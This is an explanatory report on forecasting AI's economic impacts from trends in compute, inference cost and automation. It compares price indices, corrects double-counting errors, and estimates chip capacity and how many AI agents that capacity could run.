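# Forecasting AI's impacts from interacting trends in compute, inference cost and automation

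## What are the three trends, and why forecast them together?

Forecasting the impacts of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how much work AI systems will do, what that work will cost, and how output, jobs and wages will change in response. Most numerical forecasts start from three trends. First, AI is getting cheaper to run. The fixed-performance cost, which is the lowest cost of reaching a set level of performance at a given date, falls several-fold a year. Second, the stock of computing power for AI is growing. Third, firms are automating by giving AI systems tasks that people used to do.

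These trends share causes, and each affects the other two. Someone who extrapolates each trend separately and multiplies the results can easily count one improvement twice. They can also miss a feedback loop in which cheaper AI leads, through several steps, to even cheaper AI.

### The vocabulary

Compute means computing power. Forecasters measure it in arithmetic operations or in numbers of a standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100. One H100 costs roughly $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, according to *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI built by the research group Epoch AI. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025.

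Companies use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the data. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost about $4.6 million, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on trading AI use as a commodity. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as summarising a contract for a lawyer. A company pays for a training run once and can then copy the model onto as many machines as it owns, but it pays for inference every time the model is used. Training and inference compete for the same chips, and each can partly replace the other. *GATE* assumes that 10 to 100 times more inference can make up for a training run about ten times smaller, up to a limit.

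Companies measure and price AI use in tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of a word long, so a 750-word memo is about 1,000 tokens. A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as checking one invoice against one order. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks because AI usually automates some of them long before the rest.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If a 1% price cut raises use by 1.5%, the price elasticity of use is 1.5, ignoring the minus sign. A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which an output later contributes to its own growth, as when a coding model helps its makers write the software that trains its successor. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. For example, a bank that replaces its clerks with AI counts the salaries it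 saves, but not the sales lost by the café where the clerks bought lunch.

### The arithmetic that joins the trends

Two identities, statements true by definition, tie cost, compute and work together:

*work done by AI = inference compute × work that each unit of compute performs*

*spending on AI = quantity of work × price of each unit of work*

Forecasters use the first one constantly, though not always in those words. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses it to estimate how many human researchers an AI company's chips could match. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research problems, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. The paper allows a factor of ten either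 way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million, and all of that range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens a day's work needs. The estimate also assumes that a future expert-level system will cost about as much to run as today's models.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity of the world's AI chips for agentic inference (long, multi-step jobs) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw compute grew 2.6-fold. By the same identity, dividing the first figure by the second gives the growth in the amount of this work each unit of raw compute could support, which was about 1.8-fold.

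Forecasts go wrong on the second identity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose customers pay an AI company $1 per task and spend $100 million a year, which buys 100 million tasks. A year later, the price is 25 cents and customers spend $200 million. They now get 800 million tasks, eight times as many, because spending doubled while the price fell to a quarter of what it was.

In this example, the price fell that year because a dollar came to buy twice as many chip operations and better software completed each task with half as many. The company spends a constant share of its revenue on compute and passes every saving on to customers. Its compute budget has doubled along with its revenue, and each dollar buys twice as many operations, so it has four times the physical compute. Better software doubles what that compute can do, so the company's effective compute (physical compute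 multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it) has grown eightfold.

| Calculation | Growth in tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Spending (2) × price fall (4) | 8 | Correct |
| Physical compute (4) × software efficiency (2) | 8 | Correct |
| Price fall (4) × physical compute (4) | 16 | Counts cheaper hardware twice |
| Tasks bought (8) × effective compute (8) | 64 | Counts everything twice |

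The mistake in the last row is obvious when the numbers are side by side, but it is easy to make when the eightfold rise in tasks comes from a price survey and the eightfold rise in effective compute comes from a report on data centres. The mistake in the row that gives 16 is harder to catch, because physical compute sounds unrelated to price.

*GATE* makes the overlap explicit. Its price for a unit of effective compute is 1/(H × S), where H is the number of operations a dollar of hardware buys and S is the efficiency of software. Any forecast that multiplies a price fall by growth in effective compute therefore counts H and S twice. Real data are harder to interpret because better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only the chips that companies buy next. Real prices also include the seller's profit margin, so they can fall without any chip doing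 more work.

The size of the error depends on how much of the measured price fall comes from efficiency alone. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it put the fall at about threefold a year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026. A forecaster who multiplies growth in physical compute by the raw price fall instead of the threefold efficiency gain overstates growth in AI work by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 after one year and 5 to 37 after three.

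Two growth rates can be multiplied when they do not overlap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) correctly multiplies roughly tenfold annual growth in inference efficiency by 2.5-fold growth in inference compute to get 25-fold growth in AI research effort. However, the tenfold figure assumes that all progress in training translates into more efficient inference. Using the threefold estimate instead would reduce the product to 7.5.

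### What drives what

Identities constrain a forecast but do not explain why the quantities in it change. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could produce, for a model of fixed size, has been growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continued for two years, use would rise about a hundredfold and capacity about twelvefold. That cannot happen unless large numbers of chips are sitting idle. Otherwise, prices will rise, users will move to smaller models, or growth in use will slow, and neither trend on its own shows which.

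The links between the trends start with price. Cheaper inference raises use, partly because some jobs become worth giving to AI only at the lower price. Whether total spending also rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that spending will rise, noting that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly getting more efficient. This is good evidence that efficiency doesn't have to shrink the market, but weaker evidence that efficiency caused the growth, since models were also gaining new abilities over the same years.

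More use brings AI companies revenue, which they can spend on chips, even without a boom in the wider economy. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a single AI company whose models improve can afford more chips and data out of its own growth. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors provide some of this money before the revenue arrives, because they expect future sales.

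With more chips, companies train better models and run more copies of them. In *GATE* these are separate effects: training compute widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and inference compute raises the number of "digital workers" on each of those tasks. Better models then automate more work, and some of that work is AI research. Here the chain closes. Models that help researchers find more efficient algorithms lower the cost of inference, which is where it began. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of such a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, so a single link with an elasticity near zero is enough to break it, however strong the others are. (Whether a loop is strong enough to sustain itself is a further test.)

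Several links work in the opposite direction. Chips are scarce, and a new chip factory takes about two years to go from construction to production. Epoch AI expects that when demand exceeds supply, the price of tokens from large models will rise, reversing the first link.

Research also has diminishing returns, with each improvement taking more effort than the last. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and can't get that gain again (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Tasks that only people can do also become a bottleneck, limiting output however plentiful everything else is.

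Adoption can be slow even when the technology works. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison makes AI adoption look somewhat faster than it is, because opening an account is much easier than reorganising a factory, which is what took decades with electricity.

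Lost wages are the constraint that forecasts most often leave out. Workers whose tasks go to AI may earn and spend less, leaving the firms that automated with fewer customers. The losses could be large because wages make up about 60% of US output. How much demand falls depends on who receives the money instead and what they do with it. *GATE* cannot represent this effect because it has a single representative household that stands for both workers and shareholders.

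### Three ways to make a forecast

The simplest method is to extend a trend. It relies on measured data, but it assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have projected 36-fold growth, while the later rate gives about sixfold. The trends also interact. The cost of AI fell while companies were putting large amounts of compute into training, so extending the cost trend implicitly includes a forecast of compute.

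The alternative is to write each link as an equation, choose values for the elasticities and solve for all the trends at once. This makes it much harder to count an improvement twice, because each one enters the model in only one place. But nobody has measured many of those values well, so the forecast is less grounded in data. At its default settings, Epoch AI's GATE model predicts that the world would immediately invest 20% of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI development. Epoch AI's own overview of the model, *GATE* (2025), calls this unrealistic and advises readers to use the results as a picture of the dynamics, not as precise numbers. That seems the right way to read most models of this kind at present.

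Forecasters can also ask people for probabilities, through expert surveys or on prediction platforms such as Metaculus. People can consider things that equations leave out, such as a new law, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues review, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap reasonably allows for slow adoption, and some comes from the wording. The survey dates do not show how much is due to each, or what each respondent assumed about prices or chips.

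## How fast is the cost of running AI falling?

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers held different things constant. The list price of one model may stay the same for a year while the cost of getting an exam question answered to a given standard falls by nine-tenths, because someone has released a better model at the old price. A forecaster has to know which price a rate describes before using it.

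### The cheapest way to reach a set score

Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated fixed-performance cost directly for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought* (2026). They took five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and looked for the cheapest way to reach a chosen score at different dates. Researchers call this the threshold method.

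Some earlier studies compared prices per token. Emberson and Roodman counted the full cost of each question, which matters for models that reason at length before answering. Letting such a model write more tokens costs more and often raises its score. Depending on the target score, the cheapest option may be a low-priced model that reasons at length or a high-priced model that answers briefly, so the search has to cover each model at several reasoning settings.

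Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of running AI is falling by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year (0.53^4), a 13-fold fall. Costs fell faster on mathematics (50–52% a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year) than on games (39–43% a quarter, or 7- to 10-fold a year).

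The best-known example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. That is a 725-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the 13-fold average.

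Costs fall faster for performance levels that AI has reached recently, which explains some of the spread. When AI first reaches a level, the cost of that performance falls about 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling about 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

This slowdown makes a large difference to forecasts. If the rate slows steadily between those two values, a level that AI reaches today will be roughly 350 times cheaper in two years, while a level it reached two years ago will get at most about 22 times cheaper over the same period. Compounding the 13-fold yearly average would give a 169-fold drop for both.

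The cost of running AI falls unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Someone extrapolating from that benchmark in spring 2026 could reasonably have concluded that costs had stopped falling.

The main weakness of the threshold method is that a small, cheap model can set the price by doing well on multiple-choice science questions, even if it is poor at most other things. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A commenter on their summary, using the name Mira, added that finished work also requires retries, software to check the output and a person to approve it. Mira expected these costs to fall much more slowly, which is likely because the cost of human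 review is not falling 13-fold each year.

### Pricing the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures prices more as a national statistics office would. Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages. He combined the prices with a capability scale that gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. He calculated two kinds of price index for January 2025 to July 2026.

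A matched-model index averages the price changes of all models on sale in two successive months, then links these monthly averages into a chain. A new model has no earlier price, so it enters the comparison only in its second month. This avoids comparing different products, but it misses any improvement when a new model is better but sells at the old price.

A hedonic index tries to capture that improvement by estimating what quality is worth. Zhu fits this equation to all the listings in a 13-month window:

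*log of price = constant + β × capability + month effect*

The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability. The month effect is what remains of the price after accounting for capability, so its change from one month to the next is the change in price at constant quality. Zhu moves the window forward one month at a time because β changes over time.

An invented price list for four models shows how far the methods can diverge.

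| Model | Capability | January price | July price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 2 | not on sale | $2 |
| D | 3 | not on sale | $4 |

The matched-model index does not change, because A and B cost what they did in January. By the threshold method, the price of capability 2 has halved, from $4 for B to $2 for C. In the hedonic calculation, the average log price is unchanged, but average capability has risen from 1.5 to 2. One unit of capability adds about 52% to the price in the regression on this list, so the extra half unit should have added 23%. Since prices stayed level instead, they fell about 19% at constant quality. This is less than the threshold fall because A and B are still listed and count as much as C and D, even if nobody buys them any more.

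On the real data, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89 (10% to 59%). The whole hedonic decline came from better models selling at about the old prices. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logs, while the growing capability of the models on sale lowered the index by 0.58.

The decline was also uneven. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

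The result depends heavily on the benchmarks behind the capability scale. Ten of them link older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of these for signs that developers had trained on leaked questions, and six showed such signs. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the annual log decline from 0.51 to 0.34, with an interval that included zero. Under two other ways of handling errors in the capability estimates, removing them reduced the decline from 0.75 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.38. The index uses the distances between models as well as their order, and removing the six changed how much of the price differences those distances explained.

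Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The data did not establish a decline. Some versions of the calculation showed the price rising and others showed it falling, and the interval around every estimate included zero.

### Reconciling 13-fold with 40%

A 40% fall is a 1.7-fold fall, far smaller than Epoch AI's 13-fold. Zhu's figures for completed tasks appear to conflict even more with Epoch AI's result, because the fastest fall that any of their intervals allows is about 4.6-fold a year. But they cannot refute it, because Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that provided the cheapest route to some score in Epoch AI's data, so most of the models responsible for the 13-fold fall are missing. The token counts also come from a single measurement in July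 or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month, so the series misses any savings from models that use fewer tokens to do the same job.

The results per token are better supported, but they measure something different. Zhu gives every listing equal weight, whereas Emberson and Roodman follow only the cheapest way to reach each score. For 56 models with usage records for 2025, the hedonic price decline was 1.94 a year in logs, or about 7-fold. When Zhu weighted those models by the tokens customers bought, the decline was 3.07, or about 22-fold, with an interval of roughly 5- to 58-fold. The records cover only one marketplace and one year, but buyers there seem to have seen prices fall much faster than the full list of posted prices would suggest.

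Counting only the cheapest listings does not close the gap by itself. Zhu found that the lowest price per token fell about 1.6-fold a year among models more capable than the January 2025 median, and about 2.3-fold a year among those above the 75th percentile. Token prices leave out any drop in the number of tokens used per question. These levels of capability are also fairly modest, and Roodman and Bye's results suggest that their cost should fall more slowly.

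Timing may matter too, because GPT-5.6 Luna came out near the end of Zhu's window and a new model can take a month to appear in the price data. Extending the window to August 2026 raises the hedonic decline from 0.51 to 0.73, but that isn't good evidence of a late price drop, because Zhu took August's prices from live pages, not archived ones, and the 203 models priced in both July and August had a median price change of zero. Zhu withdrew the 0.73 figure, which was the headline of an earlier version of the paper.

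### Algorithms, hardware and competition

The price of running AI can fall because models use fewer operations, each operation costs less or sellers accept smaller margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes and attributed a threefold annual fall to efficiency, out of a total annual fall of five- to tenfold. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. For their main estimates, they excluded any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

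They then looked separately at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the chips cost. A fall in these prices should therefore mostly reflect technology. Dividing the fall for all models by the open-weight fall gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition. Dividing the open-weight fall by the improvement in hardware leaves the part due to algorithms. Here are the annual factors, which multiply to the total apart from rounding:

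| Benchmark | Total | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

"Algorithms" here also includes better training data and distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers.

The hardware figure assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. Epoch AI more recently estimated that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Using that estimate would barely change the algorithmic factor, putting it at about 3.1 on both benchmarks. Hardware may contribute more than this, since Epoch AI found that chips' capacity for long, multi-step jobs grew faster than their raw compute.

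The threefold estimate is less certain than the similar results on the two benchmarks suggest. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval for the fall among open-weight models runs from 2.2- to 9.6-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, not just the best value at each date, the fall was only 1.2-fold a year, less than better hardware alone should have produced. The threefold estimate therefore applies to buyers who always switch to the best-value model.

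They also grouped models by score. The cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. This fits the slowdown with age that Roodman and Bye later reported, since AI had reached the low scores long before.

The 900-fold estimate comes from an older Epoch AI analysis, which Ben Cottier and colleagues published in 2025. They tracked the price per token for models reaching set scores on six benchmarks and found that it fell between 9- and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Cottier and colleagues were unsure whether they would last.

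Gundlach and colleagues say their own figures are lower because they counted the growing number of tokens that newer models use, started in 2024 and so missed the early years of the market, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the 2025 analysis was not ideal evidence, because it did not account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to leaked test questions. The 900-fold figure is best left out of forecasts.

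### Are investors paying for the fall?

AI companies have raised huge sums and many lose money, so prices may be falling because investors are covering more of the costs. Nils Lehr suggested this in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, and expected the decline to look much slower if the companies' losses were added to their prices.

A steady subsidy does not make prices fall faster than costs. If a company always charges half of what an answer costs to produce, its price falls at the same rate as its cost. Subsidies speed up a price fall only while they are growing, and they would have to grow very quickly to explain most of the fall in AI prices. Suppose costs fell fivefold a year while prices fell 13-fold. The price would shrink relative to cost by a factor of 2.6 each year, so a company that broke even at the start would be charging about 6 cents for every dollar of cost after three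 years. Companies' overall losses are also weak evidence that they sell individual answers below cost, because those losses include spending on training and research.

Open-weight models allow a more direct test of how much subsidies and shrinking margins contributed to falling prices. A company that hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell at a loss, because its customers can quickly move to another host of the same model. Even so, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, against 5.3-fold for all models, so subsidies and shrinking margins together explain little of the fall for science questions. They may have mattered much more for mathematics, where prices fell 4.7-fold a year for open-weight models and 11.7-fold for all models.

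This does not fully answer Lehr. Investors may be subsidising the hosts too, and the data end in November 2025, before the cheapest models in Epoch AI's study came out. The threshold method is also unusually sensitive to subsidies, because it uses the lowest price for reaching the threshold at each date, and one company selling at a heavy loss can set that price. A cautious forecaster could attribute a four- to fivefold fall per year to technology and treat any further fall as one that sellers might reverse.

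### Longer reasoning and the cost of the newest models

These falls are all for a fixed level of performance, but many users want the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even while the price of inference falls. In their illustration, if the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best model costs ten times as much to run.

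Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has argued that the second trend will be hard to avoid. Companies now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This teaches the model to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord asked how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from writing more.

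He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet that he took to be its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, then read off its score at the number of tokens the earlier model used. He attributed any advantage at that point to training and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning. On a set of hard mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points and longer reasoning added 28, with chains up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the gain on those problems, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on OTIS Mock AIME.

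These shares matter because a company pays for longer reasoning with every answer but pays for training only once. More training would not easily replace the extra reasoning. Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, using charts published by OpenAI, that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more inference or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If that estimate is right, better models will mostly mean longer and more expensive answers.

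Denain's Epoch AI article is a reply to Ord. Denain agrees that a newly reached level of ability can be expensive to use, but doubts that it stays expensive. Developers distil large models into smaller ones, train models to reason more concisely and run them on better chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost still fell to about a third, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. An index of token prices would have recorded the same change as a steep rise, apart from any adjustment for quality. (The example is hard to square with TechSpot's account of FrontierMath costs barely moving over that period, and may say more about these two models than about the benchmark.)

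Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original charts, there were few data points, and better training algorithms can steepen the curve. In one study of smaller training runs, one method's curve was more than twice as steep as another's. But he concedes that distilled models seem more brittle, that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below a certain size probably cannot do complex work.

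The later evidence favours Denain on the cost of a fixed level of ability. Roodman and Bye found that this cost falls fastest just after AI reaches the level, so users who can wait a year avoid most of the high early cost that Ord describes. Ord's argument is stronger for users who cannot wait, such as a company competing to have the best coding tool, because they always pay the price of a new level. How long that price will keep rising is much less certain, since Ord's evidence comes from a few models released by the end of 2025.

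### Choosing a rate for a forecast

The right measure depends on what the forecast is about.

| What the forecast is about | Measure to use | Annual change |
|---|---|---|
| When a task that AI can already do becomes cheap | Cost of reaching a fixed score, by age of the level | 75-fold fall at first, 4.7-fold after two years |
| How much more work the same chips can do | The algorithmic part of the price fall | About a 3-fold gain |
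| The bill for always using the best model | Cost of running record-setting models | 3- to 18-fold rise |
| The bill for a product tied to one model | Matched-model index | 7% fall |
| The real quantity of AI that total spending buys | Hedonic index, weighted by use where possible | 29% to 59% fall, unweighted |

For automation, the cost of reaching a fixed score is the closest of these measures to what an employer needs to know. A task that AI can do today at 100 times the affordable cost would become affordable in under two years if the cost fell 13-fold a year, but in almost three if it fell fivefold. Running the forecast at both rates is safer than choosing one, because the higher rate may partly reflect temporary discounts and models that do better on exams than at work. Neither rate accounts for the cost of paying people to check the output.

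The hedonic index is the natural choice for national statistics because it covers the whole market and comes with a margin of error. However, the 2025 usage records suggest that an unweighted index may badly understate how quickly prices fall for active buyers, and therefore also understate the growth in the amount of AI they use.

Existing measurements don't track how the cost of completing an ordinary task changes over time. Zhu argues that this requires counting tokens again every month, because a single count cannot show whether models are finishing the same job with less reasoning.

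## How much computing power will there be, and will cheaper AI use it up?

Cheaper AI can do more work only if there are enough chips to run it. In its public *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the largest designers have sold, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts each type into H100s by comparing how many 8-bit operations the chips can perform per second at their peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s.

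The conversion to H100 equivalents relies on specification sheets, but chips rarely run at their peak. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count also includes delivered chips that are not yet running. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

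### How fast the stock is growing

The total tripled in 2025, which means that buyers added about 13 million H100 equivalents that year. Extending the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales since 2024 gives a rough projection:

| Year | Added (H100 equivalents) | Total sold by year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million |

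If sales only doubled each year, the total at the end of 2027 would be about 100 million. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Other suppliers are growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

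Spending explains most of this growth. The hyperscalers, the giant technology companies that build most of the data centres, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which matches the yearly growth in computing power sold. The match is closer than these data justify, because capital spending also covers buildings and computers unrelated to AI. If spending stopped rising, the computing power that companies add each year would still grow, but by about half annually instead of more than doubling.

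### Why capacity for agents grew faster than raw compute

An agent is an AI system that carries out a job over many steps, such as finding a bug, editing the code and running the tests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The two figures differ mainly because agents depend heavily on memory, which raw compute leaves out because it counts only operations.

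A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to move the model's weights (the numbers set in training) out of memory. Epoch AI approximates the time for each stage as:

*time = the longer of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes to move ÷ bytes per second)*

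Its worked example is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. One reading can serve hundreds of users at once, so they share that time. But each user also has a cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. At 8,500 tokens of text, a cache takes up under 0.3 gigabytes. It grows in proportion to the text, so at 128,000 tokens it takes up about 4 gigabytes, and the caches of 120 users together are about as large as the model.

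Agents build up long histories of this kind. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, says that results from software tools typically add a lot of text, while the agent writes only a few hundred tokens and the same opening text is repeated every turn. Long inputs greatly reduce the amount of output that chips can produce. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when each has 128,000.

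Better memory therefore helps agents more than faster arithmetic. A GB300 rack has about 54% more memory than a GB200 rack, so it can hold more caches. Faster links between chips also help because they let many chips share one copy of a model. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li combined with chip sales to get the 4.6-fold figure, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as the usual count of operations. Forkast, a news site, reports an even larger jump on Artificial Analysis's benchmark for agents, where Nvidia's Blackwell generation ran roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200.

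The 4.6-fold figure is still less settled than the growth in raw compute. Six months earlier, Epoch AI had used a simpler model of the hardware and estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year for both long and short requests. No single index can fit every case because, as *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes, the balance of arithmetic, memory size and memory speed that agents need varies widely with the job and the AI model's design. A forecast about coding agents could reasonably use both rates as a range.

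Gundlach and colleagues estimate a threefold annual gain from algorithms, but they allow for only a 1.4-fold hardware gain. Multiplying their estimate by the 4.6-fold growth would therefore probably count some hardware improvement twice.

### How many agents could the chips run?

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used a four-step calculation to estimate the number of AI agents from the supply of chips.

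1. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, from 2025 through 2027. They started there because this memory is what currently limits how many chips manufacturers can make.
2. They worked out how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply.
3. They multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once. One agent means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.
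4. They compared hours. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees.

If they ran on today's most capable models, the agents would supply as many hours of work as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so roughly 33 million to 170 million agents would be running at once. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

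The choice of model affects the number of agents most. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, which is 11 to 58 times as many as on the most capable models. The estimates for the most capable models vary only fivefold. A company could use the expensive model for the few steps that need it and a cheap one for the rest, so the eventual number may well fall between these estimates.

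The length of each agent's history could matter almost as much. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, increasing the input from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens cut output by a factor of twelve. An agent that summarises its history and discards the details needs much less memory, but it may lose important information.

The headline numbers are also based on agents using all the chips. But developers need many of them for training and experiments, and other companies use them to recommend videos or choose advertisements. When Li and Bye estimated revenue, they assumed that 20% of the compute would serve paying customers. If agents used the same share, the range would fall to between 7 million and 34 million agents. Delays in building data centres would reduce it further, at least for a while.

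Step 4 compares hours, which are a poor measure of output. An agent may write in a minute what takes a person an hour, or spend all night on a mistake that a person would notice at once. An agent also produces nothing while it waits for work, and the comparison doesn't show whether there will be enough suitable work.

Epoch AI had earlier used a different method to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run when GPT-5 was its leading model. Epoch estimated from OpenAI's chips and message counts that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then estimated in two ways how many tokens equal a day of human work. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. The second used software tasks, on which GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what took a person an hour, which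 gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches produced a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Unlike Li and Bye's method, the software comparison measures completed work, which is what most forecasts need. But it applies only to tasks the model can already do, and the number of tokens a task takes varies enormously. Li and Bye's method avoids that problem by counting sessions. It also accounts for memory, which the earlier method treated only indirectly.

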